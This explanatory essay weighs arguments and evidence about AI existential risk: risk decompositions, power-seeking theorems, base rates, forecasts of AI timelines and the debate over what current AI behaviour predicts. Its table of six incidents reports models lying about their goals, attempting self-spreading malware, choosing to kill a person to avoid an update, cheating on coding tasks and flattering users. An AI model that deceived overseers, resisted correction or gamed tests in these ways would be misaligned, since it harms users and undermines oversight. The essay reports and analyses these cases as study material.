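- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They find problems with each story. A ban, for instance, would require every country to give up the benefits of better AI, and it would have to last for the thousands of years their estimates cover. Accidents might persuade people to agree to a ban, but nobody has banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

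Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. A moderate optimist who gives each story a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Someone who gives them 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A person who gives a plateau an 80% chance can put the risk below 5% only if they are more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work without a plateau.

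A reader who is cautious about speculative claims, and so gives each statement a low credence, will therefore get a high risk estimate from this argument but a low one from Carlsmith's.

| Credence in every statement | Risk from Carlsmith's six premises | Risk from the four survival stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.01% |

The two columns measure slightly different risks. Carlsmith's covers the years to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. Even so, a person who distrusts all speculation and gives every statement a 10% probability would dismiss the danger after reading Carlsmith's list and expect destruction after reading Cappelen and colleagues' list.

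Denying any of Carlsmith's premises gives a survival story. He lists these denials himself, starting with a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems and a 20% chance that, if they can, there is no strong incentive to do so. The total probability is logically the same whichever list is used. The choice of list still affects people's estimates because most people have no settled credences, so they are cautious about whichever statements they are shown.

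Some single items on the lists also contain several steps or alternatives. A ban counts as one story, but governments would have to agree on it, enforce it and keep it in force, so its probability is itself a product of several probabilities. Disempowerment counts as one premise, but it could happen in many ways.

Cappelen and colleagues say that the strong optimist, who gives each survival story a 90% chance, considers survival 6,561 times as probable as the pessimist does, who gives each 10%. That number is the ratio of their probabilities of destruction, which are 65.6% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. The optimist considers survival only about three times as probable as the pessimist does.

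Svarc's *Defending Alignment* replies only to the part of Cappelen and colleagues' paper that argues against the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that serve some people at the expense of others, which would bring AI into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation states also favour some people over others and come into conflict with many, yet this alone gives little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts that they will should have to explain how, perhaps by pointing to nuclear weapons and the people who control them.

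The comparison is a fair reason to demand a mechanism. It is less reassuring about AI, because a state needs its citizens alive to pay taxes and serve in its army, while a superintelligence might not need people.

Svarc also considers instrumental convergence, the thesis that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as power, because they help achieve almost any goal. A father can want some money and influence to look after his children without always wanting more. To predict destruction, Cappelen and colleagues would need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best option is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in their paper.

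If Svarc is right, the original argument does not show that it is unreasonable to give the alignment story 90%. But this would not show that the argument is wrong about the other stories. A moderate optimist who raises the alignment story from 50% to 90% lowers their estimated risk from 6.25% to 1.25%, while a pessimist who raises it from 10% to 90% still has an estimated risk of 7.3%. Showing that a credence of 90% is permissible also does not give anyone a reason to hold it.

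### Proving that AI will seek power

Some researchers have tried to replace informal arguments about power with mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of model, keeping options open is the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards. Suppose a simulated agent can shut down for good or go to one of three rooms and stay there, and a designer assigns four different rewards to these outcomes, one to each. Shutting down is best only when it receives the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the possible arrangements. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

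In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither this theorem nor the informal arguments are enough to establish Carlsmith's premises. An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

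Thorstad tests the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, it contains the highest reward in nine of every twelve arrangements. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents should go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sophisticated agent wouldn't, because it would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

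The theorem describes what happens when somebody shuffles the rewards, whereas developers train AI systems towards particular goals. A defender could reply that training often fails to produce the intended goals, so the goals a system ends up with may be partly due to chance. If so, the prediction depends on how training goes wrong, which the theorem does not cover. Some people instead support the prediction with an analogy between AI training and evolution.

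Thorstad criticizes arguments that AI will seek power, but he doesn't show that it won't. His criticism therefore gives people a reason to lower their credence in Carlsmith's premises about alignment and power-seeking only to the extent that they were relying on those arguments.

### What a useful model would need

The rooms in Turner's example contain no people, so a model like this cannot represent extinction. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a formal model would have to include to be informative about that outcome. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They formulate an extreme version, under which "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", would lead to human extinction.

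One argument for this hypothesis has four parts. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly, because nobody can define "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of physics. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, humans need those surroundings to live. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI will find a way around any restrictions. A model must include all four parts to test the argument, and two more conditions apply to theoretical models in general.

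| What the model needs | A model that fails |
|---|---|
| Things people care about must not be basic elements of the model | The AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | An online meeting space full of inert furniture |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The AI has some way round its restrictions, such as copying itself or influencing others | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |
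| Its designers tried to make it reasonably accurate | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| Experts can find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are | A perfect simulation of the real world |

The model with "help" and "harm" shows why the first condition matters. Its designer has already decided which action hurts people, so the AI can never do harm by misunderstanding what harm is, which is the failure the argument is about. If the model's AI behaves well, we learn nothing about whether a real AI would.

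Models simple enough to solve usually leave out something the argument depends on, and nobody can solve a model that includes everything in the real world. A model that included everything the argument depends on but could not be solved could still be useful for experiments, though not for a proof. Because of this difficulty and the danger of experimenting with powerful AI, Kovarik and colleagues think that current scientific methods might miss a real threat.

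They don't prove that no simple model could meet all six conditions, and they take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. Such an AI may be impossible to build, so the hypothesis could be true without any real AI causing extinction.

If nobody could prove that AI is dangerous even if it were, the absence of a proof is about as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the missing proof is at most weak evidence that AI is safe. For the same reason, the difficulty of modelling extinction is not evidence that it will happen.

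## Base rates, trends and the record of survival

When theory does not give a probability, people often count past cases. An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. The insurer has to choose the class, because the same driver can be grouped with others by city, age or type of car.

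Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the choice of reference class might change a car insurance estimate by only 20%. The choice matters more for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would give up the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could have counted a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own base rate.

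### Asteroids and AI

Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has ever seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know that impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy increases. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any observed, and use physics to work out how much energy a global catastrophe would take. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which makes the chance of such an impact before 2100 about 0.015%.

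The method works for asteroids because small and large ones obey the same physics. AI also has many small failures to count, such as agents that delete the wrong files, but extinction would be a different kind of failure. Most small failures happen because a system misinterprets its task or carries it out badly, whereas the extinction claim concerns a system too capable for people to stop. As AI becomes more capable, small failures could become rarer even as extinction becomes possible.

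People have therefore looked for other reference classes, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention three: the extinction of animal species, accidents that caused mass deaths, and past transformations such as the industrial revolution. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies that humanity has about a 0.007% chance of dying out by 2100. No industrial accident has killed even one in 10,000 of the world's people, which also suggests a tiny risk. Farming and industry transformed the economy without causing human extinction, but two cases prove little, because if each had carried a 30% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 49% chance of surviving both.

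Someone more worried about AI might choose the class of species that met a more intelligent competitor, as the Neanderthals did. That class suggests a high risk, but only to a person who already thinks of AI as a competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing from any of their three classes about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. That seems right, so base rates cannot replace the disputed arguments about those two questions.

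### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

When n attempts have all failed, the observed success rate is zero, but zero is far too confident an estimate of the probability of success if n is small. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a method in the eighteenth century that avoids this problem, now known as the rule of succession. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally probable.

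We can prove the rule without calculus. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 to serve as the unknown chance. Then draw another for each attempt, and count the attempt as a success if its number is lower than the first one. After n failures, the first number is the lowest of n + 1 numbers. The number for the next attempt is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 2 gaps below, between and above them, and it is a success only if it falls into the lowest gap. Therefore:

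P(success next time | n failures) = 1 / (n + 2)

If s of the attempts had succeeded, s + 1 of the gaps would lie below the first number, and the probability would be (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year from 1956 to 2019 counts as a failed attempt to build human-level AI, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2020 and a 20% chance by the start of 2036. But applied in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, even though few ambitious technologies arrive that quickly.

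In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson replaced the 50% with a smaller starting chance, which he drew from reference classes such as ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. He called the results semi-informative priors, because they use some information about how long such projects take but ignore how close AI seems to be to the goal. If the chance in the first year is 1/k, the chance after n failures is 1/(k + n). This amounts to adding k − 2 imaginary failures to Laplace's record. For a period of m years, the formula becomes:

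P(success within m years | n failures) = m / (k + n + m − 1)

| Chance in the first year (1/k) | Chance by the start of 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson favoured 1 in 300. He also tried counting attempts by growth in researchers and computing power, which gave higher figures because both were growing fast. His central estimates were an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100 of software that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

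No system meets that definition yet, so the years from 2020 to 2026 count as seven more failures. On the calendar version with a starting chance of 1 in 300, the probability of success by the start of 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.4%. Over the same years, AI went from struggling with school arithmetic to solving problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The formula doesn't reflect this progress because it counts only the years that pass without success. Davidson's figures were a reasonable place to start in 2021, but the evidence since then matters much more.

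### What survival so far shows

Each year of human history can also be treated as a trial in which extinction did not happen. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If they had faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction every year, they would have had about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. The record since the invention of nuclear weapons is much shorter, so it is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Even with a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026.

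Some researchers think that even the long record is misleading, because people could never find their own extinction in it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this problem in *Anthropic shadow*. Suppose each of 1,000 inhabited planets has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption during some long period, and four out of five eruptions kill everyone on the planet.

| What happened | Planets | Is anyone left to study the record? |
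|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | Yes |
| An eruption with survivors | 100 | Yes |
| An eruption without survivors | 400 | No |

Geologists remain on 600 planets, only 100 of which have a recorded eruption. If the geologists pooled their records, they would estimate the chance of an eruption at 17%, when it was really 50%. According to this argument, people should estimate such risks as higher than the rate in their own history.

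Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this makes the historical record a biased guide to the risk. A calculation supports him. Suppose the geologists on one planet find no eruption in their records and compare two theories, one that the chance of an eruption was 50% and the other that it was 10%. If it was 10%, 900 of the 1,000 planets have no eruption and 20 have an eruption with survivors.

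A geologist who believes in the shadow considers only planets with survivors. A clean record appears on 500 of 600 such planets under the first theory and 900 of 920 under the second, so it favours the lower risk by only about 1.17 to 1. But the geologist has left out the evidence that the planet has survivors. The chance of survivors was 60% under the first theory and 92% under the second, which favours the lower risk by another 1.53 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1. Ignoring the shadow and dividing the 90% chance of no eruption under the second theory by the 50% chance under the first gives the same answer.

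Survival can be evidence even though nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie illustrated this with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and hears them all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival is much more probable if they did. The anthropic shadow arises only for people who reason as if they were bound to find themselves on a surviving planet, and so give survival no weight. It is hard to see why anyone should reason like that about their own planet. Thomas's conclusion stands, so survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, and nobody has to correct for the catastrophes that would have prevented them from looking.

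Humanity's survival is evidence only about the dangers it has faced. Three hundred thousand years without extinction is good evidence about the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but not about the risk from superintelligence, which nobody has lived alongside.

### How a trend moved the forecasts in 2026

Forecasters can measure how far AI has come and extend the trend, instead of counting years without success. The AI Futures Project does this with a computer model, which originally relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows how long the tasks must become before AI can replace human programmers, and people disagree about whether the trend is faster than exponential. In August 2026 they therefore preferred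 to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

Their forecast dates had already been moving earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the group's dates only slightly.

The large change came in November, after the research group METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR's researchers examined test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's combined index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that help from AI accounted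 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

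In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They used this estimate and several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

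| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
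| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A toy model by Tom Davidson, who wrote the semi-informative priors report, also points to 2027 if AI software can keep improving itself without more hardware. All the authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

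The forecasts in the table agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several start from METR's findings, and most rely on data about one company, Anthropic. If the acceleration there turns out to be smaller than it appears, or temporary, several of the forecasts will be wrong at once.

The last method treats METR's estimate as certain. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's settings for the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose the chance was exactly 4%, and that METR was certain to report such a speed-up if it was real and 20% likely to report one if it was not. Credence in a real speed-up should then rise from 4% to 17%, not to 100%. Someone could reasonably go higher by trusting METR more, or by concluding that the model was wrong to make the speed-up so improbable. But if the model was badly wrong about the past year, it is also a weaker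 guide to the next one. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model and reached no firm conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published about their own progress. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who expected METR to report a large speed-up should have updated their forecast before the report came out.

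Others doubt that the trend will continue. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, lists rival explanations, including a one-time jump and companies training their models to do well on the tests. He adds that large gains in mathematics and coding would not transform society quickly if AI improved most other jobs only slowly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. If that continues, further acceleration will need more and more money and hardware.

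### The same trend, different dates

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Patel's main reason is AI's recent progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will advance in the same way, perhaps faster. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know which training methods work, which they can learn by trying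 many.

The argument raises a milder form of the reference-class problem, because it depends on whether AI research belongs in the same class as mathematics. In both fields, a result is often easy to recognise. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need a large and expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works at full scale. Progress in mathematics therefore supports Patel's forecast less strongly than equally fast progress in AI research would.

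Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knows about the same trends but expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about how far AI can improve itself with a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would find better methods, which would produce still better AI, and that this loop would probably speed up progress greatly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in that.

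What happens before 2029 will test the two views, though not decisively. If Kokotajlo's figure were exactly 50%, the arrival of such AI before 2029 would favour his view by 2.5 to 1 (4 decibans), and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1 (2 decibans). A deliberate slowdown would make the result harder to interpret, because Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that there won't be one.

### When it comes and whether it kills

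A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive is only one part of an estimate of the danger:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(powerful AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date | powerful AI by then)

Trends in capabilities bear on the first factor, and they can change a short-range forecast much more than a long-range one. Suppose Leila thinks there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and a 25% chance of catastrophe by that year if it arrives. Her credence in a catastrophe by 2035 is 10%. If the METR report persuades her to raise the 40% to 80%, that credence doubles to 20%. But suppose she was already 92% sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2100, and the report raises that to 96%. With the same 25% for the second factor, her credence in a catastrophe by 2100 rises only from 23% to 24%.

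In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates AI's capabilities and its danger separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034, based mainly on trends in the tasks that AI can complete. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity, based on how companies train values into AI and whether AI can help solve alignment in time. He would raise that figure to 50% for equally capable systems if companies took only the precautions that ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

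Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, also separates the timing of powerful AI from its danger. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He separately gives a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same danger in 2016. Ten years of trends have brought the expected date closer but left the argument for the danger largely unchanged. When Patel hosted Erdil and Kokotajlo, the question of how future AI systems would treat people also came up as a separate crux from how soon they would arrive.

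The two factors are partly dependent on each other. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 instead of 2040, researchers will have 13 fewer years to learn how to control it, and governments will have less time to agree on rules. That is a good reason to think an early arrival would be more dangerous, but a graph of test scores cannot be used to measure how much more. The added danger depends on how hard control is, and if AI also speeds up safety research, a year of that research in 2027 may produce as much progress as several earlier years.

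## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows about future ones

How dangerous a superintelligence would be depends partly on its goals, but no superintelligence exists to examine. People look instead at current AI systems, which are helpful to most users most of the time. Some take this as evidence that more capable systems will be helpful too, while others think it shows very little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares belong to the second group. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that knowing what an AI was trained to do does not let developers predict what it will want. They think a superintelligence built with today's methods would have preferences very unlike ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

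Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attacked this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, two months after the book came out. They think a theory about how training works should also predict something about existing systems, and they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. They don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and that after each surprise the two said their theory had allowed for it.

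Barnett and colleagues also count ordinary good behaviour against the theory. Every day millions of people use AI in situations that its developers never trained it for, and hardly anyone catches a system plotting to kill everyone. This argument is in tension with their first complaint, because good behaviour cannot count against a theory that predicts nothing about existing systems. The two complaints are compatible only as a dilemma, in which the theory either makes no prediction about existing systems and so gains no support from them, or makes one that has failed.

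### Six observations and two readings

The book's website does appeal to existing systems. Its page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* accepts that most AIs are helpful in typical cases. But an AI that deeply wants to help would act that way, and so would one whose stranger motives happen to coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases. They list six, and say that these look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, so the list favours a "human drives" theory. Neither side goes through the list case by case, but their readings would run roughly like this:

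| What happened | Read as alien drives | Read as human drives |
|---|---|---|
| In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware | Under pressure, a model trained to be helpful pursued something else | People lie and scheme when they feel threatened |
| In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person to avoid an update | Nobody trained them to value their own survival above a life | People kill to save themselves |
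| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, apologised and cheated again | It pursued passing scores, which only resemble working code | Students cheat, apologise and cheat again |
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Its developers did not intend this | Hitler was a person |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | It pursued users' approval at the expense of their interests | People flatter each other for approval |
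| Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide | When asked, the models say this is harmful, but they do it anyway | People also act against principles they profess |

Both columns are easy to fill in, so the list is weak evidence for either theory. Language models learned from human writing, so even a model with a very strange motive would probably use human words and commit familiar misdeeds. One forum commenter argued that aliens who wanted to persuade or threaten people would likewise use human language if they could.

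S.K., a pseudonymous commentator who annotated the Mechanize essay, offers better candidates for alien behaviour. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post messages about it online. Grok turned into "MechaHitler" after a badly written instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Almost no ordinary person would respond to such an instruction that way.

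Knowing whether the drives are alien or human would not settle how dangerous they are. S.K. remarks that if AIs have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues are less worried about human drives, noting that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic, and that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour making humans more intelligent. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes the argument that alien motives would lead to catastrophe. It recommends that developers build systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error than building systems whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued without limit.

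Suppose Leila thinks the two theories are equally likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if AI drives are alien and 15% if they are human. Her overall estimate is 22.5%. If the Mechanize essay persuades her to lower the chance that the drives are alien from 50% to 20%, her overall estimate falls only to 18%.

### Cookies and Ponzi schemes

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". A chatbot that insists it is friendly reveals little about its motives, because the company trained it until it said so. Many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely for now. On their book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* warns against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. Another page, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, compares a model's personas to masks and says the machinery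 that picks the mask is what matters.

Barnett and colleagues object that this argument would discredit anybody's good behaviour. Many goals could lead someone to bring homemade cookies to the office, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but the poisoning explanation is implausible without specific evidence of malice.

Yudkowsky (2024) had already attacked a similar way of reasoning in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money). A spokesman boasts that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years, a return of 20% a year. He calls it pure empiricism to expect the same for the next investors, and dismisses any talk of Bankman's motives as mere theory. An epistemologist answers that nobody has observed Bankman's honesty either. Whether Bankman is honest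 or scheming is hidden, and both possibilities explain the payments, because a fraud pays its first investors to attract more.

A scientist in the dialogue still feels that predicting more of the same is closer to the data. The epistemologist asks whether Bankman's fund will therefore keep paying forever. The scientist says no, because a nuclear war, for example, would stop it, and so admits to using other knowledge to decide how long the past pattern will continue. Yudkowsky concludes that when two theories explain the same narrow set of observations, people have to ask which is more probable given everything else they know. In this case, they know that honest funds that reliably earn 20% a year are rarer than dishonest ones that claim to.

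The two stories have the same structure, though they are used to teach opposite lessons. A poisoner would bring cookies just as a generous colleague would, and a fraudulent fund would pay its first investors just as an honest one would. In each case the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the evidence barely changes the odds and the conclusion depends on the prior. Eating a cookie is reasonable if one colleague in ten million is a poisoner, but investing is foolish if half of all funds that promise such returns are frauds. Before using either story to judge AI, we need to know how often training produces motives that only look friendly.

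What the behaviour of present AI systems shows about future ones depends on how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped human drives so that people would pass on their genes. Those drives worked well for prehistoric humans, but birth rates collapsed after people invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues think this is a poor comparison, because evolution can only change the genome, which doesn't contain what a person learns in a lifetime. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which directly adjusts all the numerical settings of a network. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like learning in a brain, as when a child brought up where everyone condemns lending money at interest almost certainly comes to condemn it too.

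S.K. answers that upbringing often fails, for example when people are raised not to have sex outside marriage. Another objection is that several motives could produce identical behaviour in training, and however finely gradient descent adjusts a network, it cannot select among them based on their results. This is a sound reason not to infer an AI's motives from its training data. But it doesn't settle which of those motives training tends to produce, and the comparison with learning in a brain may still give some guidance on that.

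### Is the end easier to predict than the path?

When critics complain that pessimists about AI predict nothing before the outcome they fear, pessimists usually reply that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Someone playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without being able to foresee its moves. An atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion.

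These are real examples, but people trust the predictions because they have watched many atoms decay and many players lose, and nobody has watched a superintelligence. The theories behind the examples also predict intermediate results, such as that about half of a large group of atoms will have decayed after a minute. Similarly, someone who forecasts that a virus will infect millions of people within five months should have some idea of how many it will infect within two. A theory that predicts nothing before the final outcome is suspicious, though it need not predict everything that happens before then.

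In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a spokesman for Bankman's fund calls the critics' theory unfalsifiable because they admit that the fund might survive another two years, and he calls his own promise scientific. An epistemologist replies with the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. Although a single toss can refute only the second theory, that is no reason to assume that every coin always lands heads.

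The coin also supports part of the opposing argument. If it lands heads ten times in a row, that result was 1,024 times as likely under the theory that it always lands heads as under the theory that it is fair. Evidence favours a theory that concentrates its probability on what happens over one that spreads it across many outcomes. One critic of the pessimists argued along these lines that if human goals are very hard to convey to a machine, a chatbot that usually understands what people mean should have been surprising. His own theory, that models mostly pick up the behaviour in their training data, made such a chatbot likely. If the chatbot had a 30% chance under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second, its existence favours the second by 3 to 1.

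A pessimist replied that he had always expected AI to look great until it failed catastrophically, so both sides had predicted the chatbot equally well. This is like a third theory of the coin, that it lands heads until somebody bets a fortune on it and then lands tails. Ten heads in a row fit this theory as well as the theory that the coin always lands heads. So the critic's argument works against pessimists who expected trouble by now, or who expected nothing in particular, but not against those who expected AI to behave well while it was weak. We can check the record to see what a given pessimist expected. Someone who adopts the third theory only after seeing the heads gets no credit for predicting them.

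### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason why good results now may not carry over to future systems. They divide AI development into a time "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and a time "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the "before" period, but those ideas have to work on the first try in the "after" period.

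Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They expect a long period in which AI, like Microsoft today, is hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that period, people would notice problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes, and as they would if they used genetic engineering to make each generation of humans more intelligent. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI's models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without any single breakthrough, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

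The argument that people get only one try assumes that above some level of AI power a failure can't be repaired, but it doesn't assume a sudden jump to that level. A slow transition would give people more practice, but only with systems below that level. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which might behave until they are all fully grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know this about them.

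A better reply from optimists is that there may never be a decisive moment. Control might pass gradually to many AI systems, with people and other systems able to contain each failure. If today's training methods keep working a little beyond human ability, well-behaved AIs could also help align their slightly more capable successors. This makes it important to learn when the methods will stop working. In 2019 some researchers doubted that simple training on human feedback would produce a model as well behaved as GPT-4, and they had reason to become more optimistic when it did.

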